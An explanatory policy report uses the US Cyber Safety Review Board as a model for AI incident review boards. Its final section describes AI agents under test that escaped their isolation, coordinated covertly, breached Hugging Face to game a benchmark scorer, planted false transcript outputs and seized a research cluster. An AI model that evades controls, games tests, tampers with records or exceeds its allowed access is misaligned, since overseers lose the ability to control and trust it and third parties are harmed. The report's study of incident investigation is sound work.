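# The US Cyber Safety Review Board as a Model for AI Incident Review Boards

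## How the Cyber Safety Review Board was built, and what it took from air-crash investigation

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was a panel of government officials and private experts in the US Department of Homeland Security that reviewed major cyber incidents and published what it learned. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, it began work in 2022, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures but cannot impose them. Some people now want a similar standing board to review serious failures of artificial intelligence (AI), and they cite the CSRB as an example or a warning. Its usefulness as either depends on how much of the NTSB's method it adopted.

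### How the NTSB investigates a crash

An air-crash investigation starts with the airline's duties. Under the NTSB's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an aircraft's operator must file a report within ten days of an accident, with a statement from every crew member fit to give one. It must also preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recorders, and its internal memoranda about the accident. Until investigators take custody, nobody may move wreckage except to free people, protect the public or prevent further damage.

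The NTSB's managers then decide whether to launch an investigation. According to *The Investigative Process*, the agency investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 accidents in other kinds of transport. Its inquiry takes priority over any other federal agency's unless officials suspect a crime. NTSB staff have the first right to examine wreckage and interview witnesses, and they alone decide when and how to test the evidence.

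Under the NTSB's "party system", the investigator in charge brings in organizations whose people or products were involved in the accident. For a plane crash, these usually include the airline, the crew unions, the makers of the airframe and engines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. NTSB investigators lead working groups in their own fields, and the parties supply the groups' members. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* estimates that a major case can draw on more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties.

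Companies take part on strict terms. They may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or claimants. Their representatives sign an NTSB form under which a party must not withhold anything relevant to the accident and can be removed if it misbehaves. An airline that runs its own internal review has to hand over the findings. The parties take no part in the analysis. They can propose findings, but agency staff write the draft report. In major cases, the board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms, vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). The agency aims to finish within 12 to 24 months.

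Borrowing experts from the companies under investigation can compromise the agency's independence. In *Safety in the Skies*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) urged the agency to strengthen this arrangement, known as the party process. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questioned the agency's independence because of the arrangement, and counted fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year.

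The NTSB sends its recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, companies and local governments. Its staff stay in contact with the recipients, track their progress and lobby for adoption. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* points out that the agency cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to do anything. The U.S. Code (2011) does, though, have a section on how the Secretary of Transportation responds to the agency's recommendations.

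Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine the regulators as well as the airlines. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents, and ask a federal court to enforce them. Companies compelled to give evidence get some protection in return. NTSB inquiries are no-fault, meaning they do not decide rights, liability or blame, and under the U.S. Code no part of an NTSB report may serve as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. One federal court struck out a report under this rule even though the other side argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

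### What the executive order created

The CSRB grew out of the SolarWinds affair, an espionage campaign discovered in December 2020. Intruders broke into about nine federal agencies and a hundred companies, many of them through software from the firm SolarWinds. Five months after the discovery, section 5 of the White House's *Executive Order 14028* (2021) instructed the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a review board. The Secretary did so under a general power to create advisory committees in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The board had no statute of its own, and the Secretary had to renew it every two years.

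The order gave seats to the Departments of Defense and Justice, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that helps protect civilian networks. The department's Secretary chose the private members from cybersecurity and software suppliers, and named a chair and deputy every two years, one from government and one from industry. A representative of the White House budget office joined when a review concerned civilian federal systems.

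In his written Senate testimony, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, the think-tank researcher Trey Herr (2024) described a board of seven officials and seven people from firms such as Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon. All kept their regular jobs, and five full-time employees supported them. The charter also provided for subcommittees.

The Secretary convened the board, and had to do so after any cyber incident serious enough for the government to form a Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body for managing the response. The president could also order a review, and the Secretary could call one at any time, but section 5 did not let the board open a case by itself. The director of CISA sent the board's reports to the Secretary, who passed them to the president, and the public received a version without classified material. Herr noted that this arrangement was awkward because a review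 of a break-in at a civilian agency would have to examine CISA's own work. The NTSB had the same problem with the FAA while both were part of the Department of Transportation.

| | NTSB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order, with renewal every two years |
| Members | Five, full-time, confirmed by the Senate | Officials and industry staff, all part-time |
| Staff | Hundreds | Five |
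| Who opens a case | The agency | The Secretary or the president |
| Evidence | Subpoenas, custody of wreckage, control of testing | Voluntary cooperation |
| Role of companies | Help to find facts, excluded from the analysis | Industry staff sat on the board |
| Report in civil damages suits | Inadmissible | No rule in the order |
| Recommendations | Advisory, with tracking of replies | Advisory, with no duty to track |

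The CSRB thus inherited the NTSB's purpose and its lack of enforcement power. It did not inherit the tools for getting evidence.

### Where the comparison with aviation holds and where it breaks

The idea of a "cyber NTSB" goes back at least to a 1991 National Research Council report. In the spring of 2021, Harvard's Belfer Center organized a workshop where more than 70 experts discussed the idea, and the executive order came out as they were finishing. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) presents the findings, which are those of its three authors and not a consensus of the participants.

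On their account, the analogy holds best for the gap that such a board would fill. Many people investigate cyber incidents, but for purposes other than the board's. Response firms work for the victim and want the intruder out. Insurers need to know whether to pay, and prosecutors want a conviction. Companies often run their inquiries through law firms to keep the results out of court, and may prefer to limit what they find. Even specialists can get the causes wrong. One participant presented a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five breaches. Another, who had been an expert witness in litigation over one of them, replied that the paper was mistaken and that the facts of the case had never become public.

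The SolarWinds case shows both the value and the limits of a company's own inquiry. The security firm FireEye uncovered the campaign by investigating a single suspicious login on its own network, with over 100 employees working on the case for weeks. But it never explained publicly why its other tools had missed the intruders, which an outside investigator would have had reason to ask.

The workshop participants also thought it was worth copying how crash investigators look for a chain of contributing factors. Security teams tend to look for one root cause, or one employee to blame.

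Cyber incidents differ considerably from air crashes. A crash kills people, often including the pilot, so everyone in aviation has a stake in preventing the next one, whereas most cyber incidents have not put lives at risk. Pilots and airlines also answer to a regulator that can take away their licences, while the software industry is largely unregulated. A breach leaves no crash site, so a board may never hear of one that the victim keeps quiet. Even so, far too many incidents surface for a board to investigate them all. European authorities received 41,502 breach notifications in the second half of 2018. Knake and colleagues suggested a threshold of $20 million in losses, which would have produced roughly 50 investigations in five years.

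Cyber incidents also differ from most air crashes in that they usually involve an adversary. The NTSB hands the lead to the police or the FBI when a crash turns out to be a crime, but a cyber board that did the same would have almost nothing left to review. Attackers also read published reports and may change their methods in response. The workshop report did not treat this as a decisive objection, since many intruders still exploit old flaws that already have fixes. Herr proposed that the board focus on the system that failed and leave the culprits to others.

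The NTSB's party system is also harder to use for large cyber incidents. A dozen parties can work on a plane crash investigation, but the SolarWinds attack had more than a hundred direct victims. The NTSB can address much of its advice to one regulator, while a cyber board has to persuade software makers, their customers and several agencies.

Reporting of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, may be easier to adapt to cybersecurity. A separate NASA program receives about 100,000 confidential reports of them from aviation each year and quickly removes the names, so that reporters can't be identified through a later subpoena. In cybersecurity, a company that has stopped an attack has less to fear from lawsuits and looks better when it describes what happened. Palo Alto Networks blocked the SolarWinds intruders and traced them to its SolarWinds server, but did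 not investigate further. If it had done so or shared what it knew, the campaign might have been discovered sooner, according to the workshop report.

Most of these differences make a cyber board's task harder than the NTSB's. They also weaken the case for relying on goodwill, because software companies mostly lack the incentives that make airlines cooperate.

### The Senate hearing of January 2024

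By the time the board had published two reports, the Department of Homeland Security was asking Congress to make it permanent. Three witnesses discussed the board's design at a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing on January 17, 2024, published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). They were Herr; Tarah Wheeler, who ran a security company for small businesses and had co-written the Harvard report; and John Miller, who represented the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group of 80 large technology companies.

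Wheeler criticized the part-time membership. If the NTSB worked like the CSRB, she said, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer would be investigating crashes. She wanted an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators. She thought the board's recommendations so far amounted to patching software and using better login security, which everyone in the field already knew.

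Some of Miller's members valued security firms' view of worldwide threats, while others feared that competitors would use their seats for commercial advantage. Herr doubted that a board free of all conflicts of interest would know enough about the systems it examined. He proposed making half the members full-time, under a full-time chair appointed by the president, with published rules on when members must step aside. He also called a staff of five a disservice to the public interest, given that the NTSB has hundreds of employees.

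The three agreed more about the choice of cases, which they all wanted to be more open. Miller said that his members understood the reason for the first review, of a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, but had doubts about the second, of the hacking group Lapsus$. Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 government bodies that already did similar reviews. Herr replied that the board was worth having if it explained how particular systems failed, and he suggested in writing that it should also explain why it had chosen not to review a major incident.

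Senator Richard Blumenthal said that many of the NTSB's excellent recommendations go unimplemented. Herr answered that the FAA at least has to consider them, and that Congress could place a similar duty on the two or three federal agencies that matter most for cybersecurity.

The sharpest disagreement was over subpoena power. Wheeler recalled a lawyer telling her to "shut up" while she was trying to stop a leak, and said the real answers often lay about three layers below what the board was getting. She still opposed giving subpoena power to the board as it stood, because it could look anti-competitive if industry members used it and like backdoor regulation if officials did. She thought an independent board should have it. Herr wanted powers like the NTSB's, because without them the board could learn nothing from a company or government office that refused to cooperate, and people would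 most want to hide the worst cases of negligence. He speculated that the lack of subpoena power might be one reason the board never reviewed SolarWinds, the first case the order had assigned to it.

Miller thought the request was premature because CISA was still writing the rules for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, and nobody knew what companies would have to disclose. He also thought subpoenas would put the agency in "a more adversarial position" with firms that had worked with it as partners, and would have companies compelling evidence from their competitors. He preferred to encourage cooperation by protecting whatever the board received from lawsuits, enforcement actions and public-records requests.

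The word "adversarial" points to a broader objection, that compulsion makes companies less candid. A firm that expects a subpoena may answer through its lawyers and write less down. Miller did not go that far in his oral testimony, and Knake and colleagues left the effect on corporate record-keeping for further research. But they were convinced that companies would not cooperate fully if cooperation were voluntary. Congress had already offered legal protection for sharing cyber information, notably in a 2015 law, and disclosures had not risen much. Fear of lawsuits also made companies careful about what they said even when the board had no power to compel them. In aviation, investigators can issue subpoenas but seldom do, and cooperation is good. However, airlines have other reasons to cooperate, so their example cannot show whether subpoena power would make software companies less candid.

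In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security sent Congress a proposal to write the board into law and let it request information, then subpoena anyone who did not comply. Regulators and plaintiffs could not have based a case against a company on information it volunteered, but subpoenaed material would have had no such protection. A company that expected to have to hand over information eventually would have had good reason to volunteer it early. Herr praised this part of the plan but objected that the proposal let the Secretary, rather than the board, decide when to bring in outside experts.

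The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, closed the hearing by saying that its members would consider reforms and "perhaps codifying" some of the board's rules. Congress did not pass the proposal. A year later, the board still drew its authority from the executive order, and the department could dismiss its members without congressional approval.

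## The board's three completed reviews and the one that was cut short

The board finished three reviews before the department dismissed its members. The first covered a software flaw that had affected almost everyone, so few of the board's witnesses had much to hide. In the third, the board examined the mistakes of one of the world's largest companies and depended much more on that company's willingness to talk.

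### Log4j instead of SolarWinds

Log4j is a free software component that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a serious flaw in it to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports it. Someone made the flaw public before the foundation released a fix. Organizations everywhere had to find and update their copies before attackers exploited them, but nobody had a list of where Log4j was in use. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks.

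For its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organizations and individuals. It found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, although nobody had authoritative figures. It called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in some systems for a decade or longer. Its 19 recommendations ranged from keeping a software inventory to paying for the upkeep of open-source code. The board titled one group of them "Drive Existing Best Practices for Security Hygiene", which gives some support to Wheeler's complaint at the Senate hearing that the board was telling people in the field what they already knew.

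The board's *Review of the Inaugural Proceedings of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) called Log4j an "easy" case for winning cooperation, because few of the organizations involved were under investigation. More than 80 companies responded, but some refused all or part of what the board asked for. China's government sent a statement but did not answer a question about whether it had punished Alibaba for reporting the flaw. The board expected cooperation to be harder to get when an incident centered on a single organization with reasons to keep quiet. It was also short of staff, and members filled the gaps in their own time. The work took 136 days instead of the 90 that the executive order allowed.

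The order had assigned SolarWinds to the board as its first case, but CISA's director, Jen Easterly, commissioned the Log4j review instead. The board did not mention SolarWinds or explain the change in its self-assessment. Log4j was still an active danger when the board first met in February 2022. That would explain why Log4j came first, but not why the board never went back to SolarWinds. Herr guesses that the board lacked the power to get the evidence, which would fit the board's own worries about single-company cases.

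### Lapsus$ and the victims who declined

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, based mainly in the United Kingdom and Brazil. In late 2021 and 2022, it broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, stole source code and demanded money, though it rarely followed up on its demands. Many of its methods were simple. Some attacks of this kind began with a SIM swap, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone and then receives the victim's login codes by text.

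The board consulted nearly 40 organizations and individuals and about 130 published sources for its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). Several victims took part, but others declined. The board thought it had still learned enough for a meaningful review, but it cited the refusals when it argued for a limited subpoena power.

In its review of the Lapsus$ hacking group, the board concluded that text messages and phone calls were too weak for confirming logins, and that companies often overlooked their contractors' security. Its ten recommendations included moving to passwordless logins and making phone companies check more carefully before transferring a number. It also recommended that federal regulators oversee those checks and that Congress consider programs that steer young hackers away from crime.

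The board named victims only if they agreed or if the information was already public, citing its founding principle that it was "not focused on finger-pointing". That principle was fairly easy to keep in a study of methods that had worked against many companies, but the next case centered on one company.

### The Microsoft Exchange Online review

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, read email in the Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In August, the Secretary of Homeland Security assigned the case to the board, along with a wider study of how cloud companies check their users' identities.

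The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the intruders, Storm-0558, got in. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge tokens.

Two failures by Microsoft made the stolen key useful to the intruders. The company had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer account keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open the email of companies and government agencies too. With the key and the flaw, the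 intruders could have entered almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

In mid-June, the State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed. The department found it because it paid extra for a log that showed access to individual mailboxes, and its security staff had written an alert to search that log. Most victims had no such log. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft and could not examine the earlier activity itself because Microsoft had not collected that data for customers without the premium license.

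#### What Microsoft supplied and what stayed unknown

The board took evidence from 20 organizations, including Microsoft, four other big cloud providers, several security firms, government victims and the British cybersecurity agency. Microsoft gave extensive briefings and written answers, and the board's leaders thanked it for "full cooperation". Microsoft said its internal investigation had 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break encryption. It also disclosed that Storm-0558 had entered its corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer at a firm Microsoft had bought. Microsoft believed this intrusion was connected to the theft but had no specific evidence of a connection.

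When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, or whether the group had taken other keys.

Microsoft had told the public otherwise in a September 2023 blog post, which traced the key to a "crash dump", a file that a computer saves when a program fails. The company soon realized that it had found no such file containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but left the post uncorrected. When the board asked in writing about its plans for the post, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal material protected by attorney-client privilege. After several more questions from the board, it published a correction on March 12, 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

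#### How the board reached its verdict without subpoenas

The government released the report on April 2, 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

The board could go so far partly because it did not have to rely on Microsoft alone. The State Department had its own logs, and CISA had re-created most of the attack. Officials had also used legal process to obtain a copy of a server that the intruders had rented, and the FBI and CISA had analyzed it. The board therefore benefited from other agencies' power to compel evidence.

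Google, Amazon and Oracle told the board how they protected their own login systems, and the board drew up a list of safeguards from their answers. Each was already used by at least one major provider and would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. This is the best evidence for the board's finding that the intrusion was preventable. If Microsoft had retired the old key on schedule, the key would not have worked in 2023, and if its software had distinguished between the two kinds of key, no government agency's email would have been exposed. The evidence is weaker on the theft itself, because nobody knew how the group had stolen the key, so the board could not show that the group would have failed to steal a newer one.

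A subpoena might have led Microsoft to correct its blog post sooner, or produced internal documents about why it stopped replacing its keys. It would not have revealed how the key was stolen, because Microsoft did not have the logs that might have shown this. A subpoena also does not ordinarily overcome attorney-client privilege. The case shows that a board without compulsory powers can reach a harsh conclusion about a company that chooses to cooperate, but it does not show what would have happened if Microsoft had refused.

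Conflicts of interest became more serious because the board used competitors as witnesses. Twelve members took part in the review, whereas the board had described itself in 2022 as having 15. None of the twelve came from a big cloud provider. Heather Adkins of Google, the deputy chair for the first two reviews, did not take part, and Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, served as deputy chair. The board had set up procedures for conflicts of interest in its first year, but in its Microsoft report it listed the participants without explaining who had stepped aside or why.

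#### Whether the verdict fits a no-fault model

The board's review of Microsoft did not assign blame in the narrow legal sense, because it imposed no penalty and did not decide whether Microsoft had broken any law or contract. Like crash investigators, the board named the company and described its errors, and its account of one missed safeguard after another resembles their search for contributing factors.

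But the board also judged conduct that had not caused the intrusion. Its seven grounds for its conclusion about Microsoft's security culture included the delay in correcting the blog post, which came after the attack was over. Another was a separate break-in by Russian intelligence, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 and which the board acknowledged was outside its review. The board also cited the company's importance to the economy and national security, which raises the standard Microsoft should meet but does not explain what went wrong. Together, these grounds are closer to an assessment of the company than to a finding about one incident.

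A good argument for this breadth is that customers were making decisions based on a false explanation, and the board would have helped mislead them by keeping quiet. But it may have made later reviews harder. Microsoft had volunteered evidence without the protection of the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of civil damages suits, and the board then rebuked it in a public report that any plaintiff's lawyer could read. Other companies might reasonably have decided to say less. The board's next case, which involved nine telephone and internet companies, would have given some indication of whether they did.

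### What became of the recommendations

The Microsoft report contained 25 recommendations. The board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific deadlines, and to consider pausing new features in the meantime. It wanted all cloud companies to provide basic security logs at no extra charge, to report suspected attacks by foreign states and to correct false statements promptly. It also called for a recognizable emergency alert for victims. Congressman Don Bacon, whose account the intruders had entered, thought Microsoft's email telling him to change his password might be a fraud.

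Microsoft had started on some of the recommended changes before the report appeared. It announced a security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and the board noted that it had recently made detailed logs available without an extra charge. These changes were not responses to the recommendations, though the pending review may have encouraged them. The correction of the blog post is easier to credit to the board, because Microsoft made it after the board asked about it repeatedly. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. This was a significant public commitment, but the assurance came from Microsoft itself.

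The main public record of what followed the first two reviews is the board's own *2023 Year in Review* (2024), a short summary that lists later events under each report. The strongest entry is about rules the Federal Communications Commission adopted in November 2023 to protect phone customers from SIM swaps. The commission's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, cited the board's recommendation. The commission has the power to bind companies, and it did roughly what the board had advised.

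The other entries are harder to assess. CISA and the National Security Agency issued guidance on secure logins two months after the Lapsus$ report, and CISA published a plan for open-source software about a year after the Log4j report. Both match what the board had asked for, but both agencies had seats on the board and were already working on these problems. The summary also lists a White House proposal to make federal contractors report incidents quickly. The summary does not show that the board's advice caused any of these steps, and it leaves out the recommendations nobody had acted on.

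CISA's web page, *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, said the board had a "direct path" to the Secretary and the president to ensure that its recommendations were carried out. However, the executive order set up nothing like the NTSB's system for following up on recommendations. In its Microsoft report, the board tried to create a partial substitute by asking CISA to check every year which safeguards the major cloud companies had adopted and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. The published results would have helped outsiders check whether Microsoft kept its promises.

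Even advice about the board's own operations was slow to take effect. In 2024, GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve how the board worked, and the department agreed. According to FedScoop, GAO had found that CISA had not fully acted on earlier recommendations to improve the board.

Adoption of the board's recommendations would not prove that its reviews reduced the number of successful attacks. As the board had forecast, Log4j was still a top target in 2023, according to a report it cited by the internet company Cloudflare, which meant that many attackers still thought the flaw worth trying. In September 2023, a month after the Lapsus$ report, hackers used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM. Most companies could not replace their login systems in a month, so those attacks are little evidence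 of whether the advice was sound. Measuring its effect would require figures on comparable attacks before and after companies adopted it, but the board had noted in the Log4j case that reporting was still largely voluntary.

### Salt Typhoon and the dismissal

In late 2024, the board began reviewing the hacking of nine US telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, another group with links to the Chinese government. On January 20, 2025, the day President Donald Trump returned to office, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, signed a memo ending all memberships on the department's advisory committees. He cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

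Huffman did not name the board in the memo, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. Axios reported in *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that the same order emptied the department's AI Safety and Security Board. His stated reason was therefore about committees in general, not the board's reports or the Salt Typhoon review.

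Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that replacing advisers was fairly standard when administrations changed, but that anything that delayed the review of Salt Typhoon was unfortunate. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, suspected that Trump wanted to fill the board with loyalists and feared that the review would be delayed.

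The delay became permanent. In May 2025, Senator Mark Warner and three other Democrats asked Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). They wrote that the Salt Typhoon review had in effect ended on the day of the memo. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had asked Noem to examine the board's structure before appointing anyone, because he saw nothing in place to prevent conflicts of interest.

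The department had still announced no new members when Hanson (2026) reported on the board for Newsweek that November, in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. Huffman's memo had removed the members without repealing the executive order that created their seats. That order apparently still stood in June 2025, since the Congressional Research Service found in *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) that the administration had not revoked earlier cybersecurity orders. The board thus seems to have formally existed without members for at least some months.

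The most direct loss was the Salt Typhoon report. Many companies and agencies had studied the hacks for their own purposes, but lawyer and former Homeland Security official Paul Rosenzweig complained in *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026) that the public never got an independent review. The dismissal also broke up a group that had spent three years learning to run such inquiries, just as it was taking on several powerful companies at once.

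Rosenzweig was writing after a run of failures in November 2026. Within six days, Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide, the FAA halted departures across the country, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down. Officials and executives said the failures were not attacks. The FAA investigated its own failure alongside the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the sites involved, and Microsoft wrote its own account of its failure. Hanson reported that no federal agency published an account examining the failures together. He also cautioned that the board had never reviewed an accidental outage, so nobody can know whether it would have taken these cases.

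## The Hugging Face breach of 2026: an AI incident investigated without a board

In July 2026, about eighteen months after the board lost its members, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, often over many steps. No standing government body was responsible for investigating the breach. OpenAI investigated itself and chose the outsiders who would check part of its account.

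### What happened in July

OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking ability. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so that it could measure the most the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board, and attacked Hugging Face to try to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never planned to release did most of this. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

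On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring detected suspicious activity on July 19. The company connected that activity to the breach the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

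OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When agents caused an outage in early July, the managers handling it did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they repaired the damage and let the tests resume. In August the company said it was still reviewing how this had happened. A crash investigator would want to know why the warning did not reach the right people, but OpenAI did not open that question to outsiders.

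### The investigation OpenAI arranged

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the intrusion, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 24, executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more details. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, were assessing the agents' behavior.

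According to The Decoder, METR was urging AI companies to log incidents of this kind and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The researchers would ask what had motivated the agents and how their training had produced those motives.

The terms at OpenAI were narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that the company requested the analysis and limited it to the events of July 7 to 13. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote that OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff.

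METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Some were, but the investigators found that agents most often joined to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer. OpenAI said the same in August. Most agents already had the answers and wrongly believed that the scorer would reject them for cheating. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore have done little to stop those agents.

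The agents had tried to tamper with the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs that agents had planted. These were crude trials and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original records for that week. The agents mostly tried to fool the automated scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, the investigators had to consider whether the agents had altered the records, a problem that crash investigators do not face with aircraft.

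Three people could not read all the transcripts closely in six days. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the investigators relied on OpenAI's models to analyze the transcripts, using an estimated $400,000 of credits from the company, and that they warned this could weaken the investigation. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5% of the activity. In one case, a model's summary of a transcript did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

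The investigators could not query the main model at all because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments to find out when the model would behave the same way again.

### What the outsiders could not settle

OpenAI's terms excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of its own investigation and its plans for repairs. They also excluded the agents' activity since May and their later break-in at OpenAI, where they took control of a research cluster on July 19. The public depends largely on the company's account of these matters.

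OpenAI's account is detailed and partly unflattering to the company. It found that training had reinforced cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. This is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the attack. But the METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

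Like the CSRB in its Microsoft review, METR relied on voluntary cooperation, named the company, imposed no penalty and published its findings. METR finished about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while the Microsoft review took about seven months. METR could also read the attackers' reasoning, which the board could not do with the Chinese hacking group in the Microsoft case.

The largest difference was who set the questions. Microsoft could not limit the board to one week or stop it from examining the company's safeguards. The board could also check Microsoft's answers against evidence from other agencies, whereas METR depended on what OpenAI gave it.

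OpenAI could also redact the report. In an opening statement reposted by beSpacific (2026), the investigators wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Readers cannot verify this. The government, not the company under review, decided what to withhold from the CSRB's reports.

None of this shows that METR softened its findings. OpenAI let the team return twice for more data, and Greenblatt called the access "an excellent precedent". But METR can return only with OpenAI's permission, which is a weakness. An outside evaluator that expects to ask for access again has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, and a company that dislikes the first report can refuse access for a second.

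### Where the reporting laws stopped

Governments might have learned more through an incident reporting scheme, which requires developers to tell an authority when something goes wrong. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) found that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report an AI agent's escape. The binding rules come from a few states and the European Union.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
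|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Position in July 2026 | In force | Not in force until January 2027 | In force |
| Hugging Face breach | Below the threshold, officials said | Not applicable | OpenAI notified the authorities |

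Illinois has passed SB 315, which has the same deadline and starting date as New York's law. The three state laws share a narrow definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Fischer and Presta judged that no escape so far had clearly met it.

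Even a qualifying report would not have led automatically to an inquiry, because neither California's law nor New York's requires an independent investigation of what went wrong. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives and may pass them to lawmakers or other agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymized summary every year. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the law, and New York will be able to fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). These penalties help enforce the duty to report.

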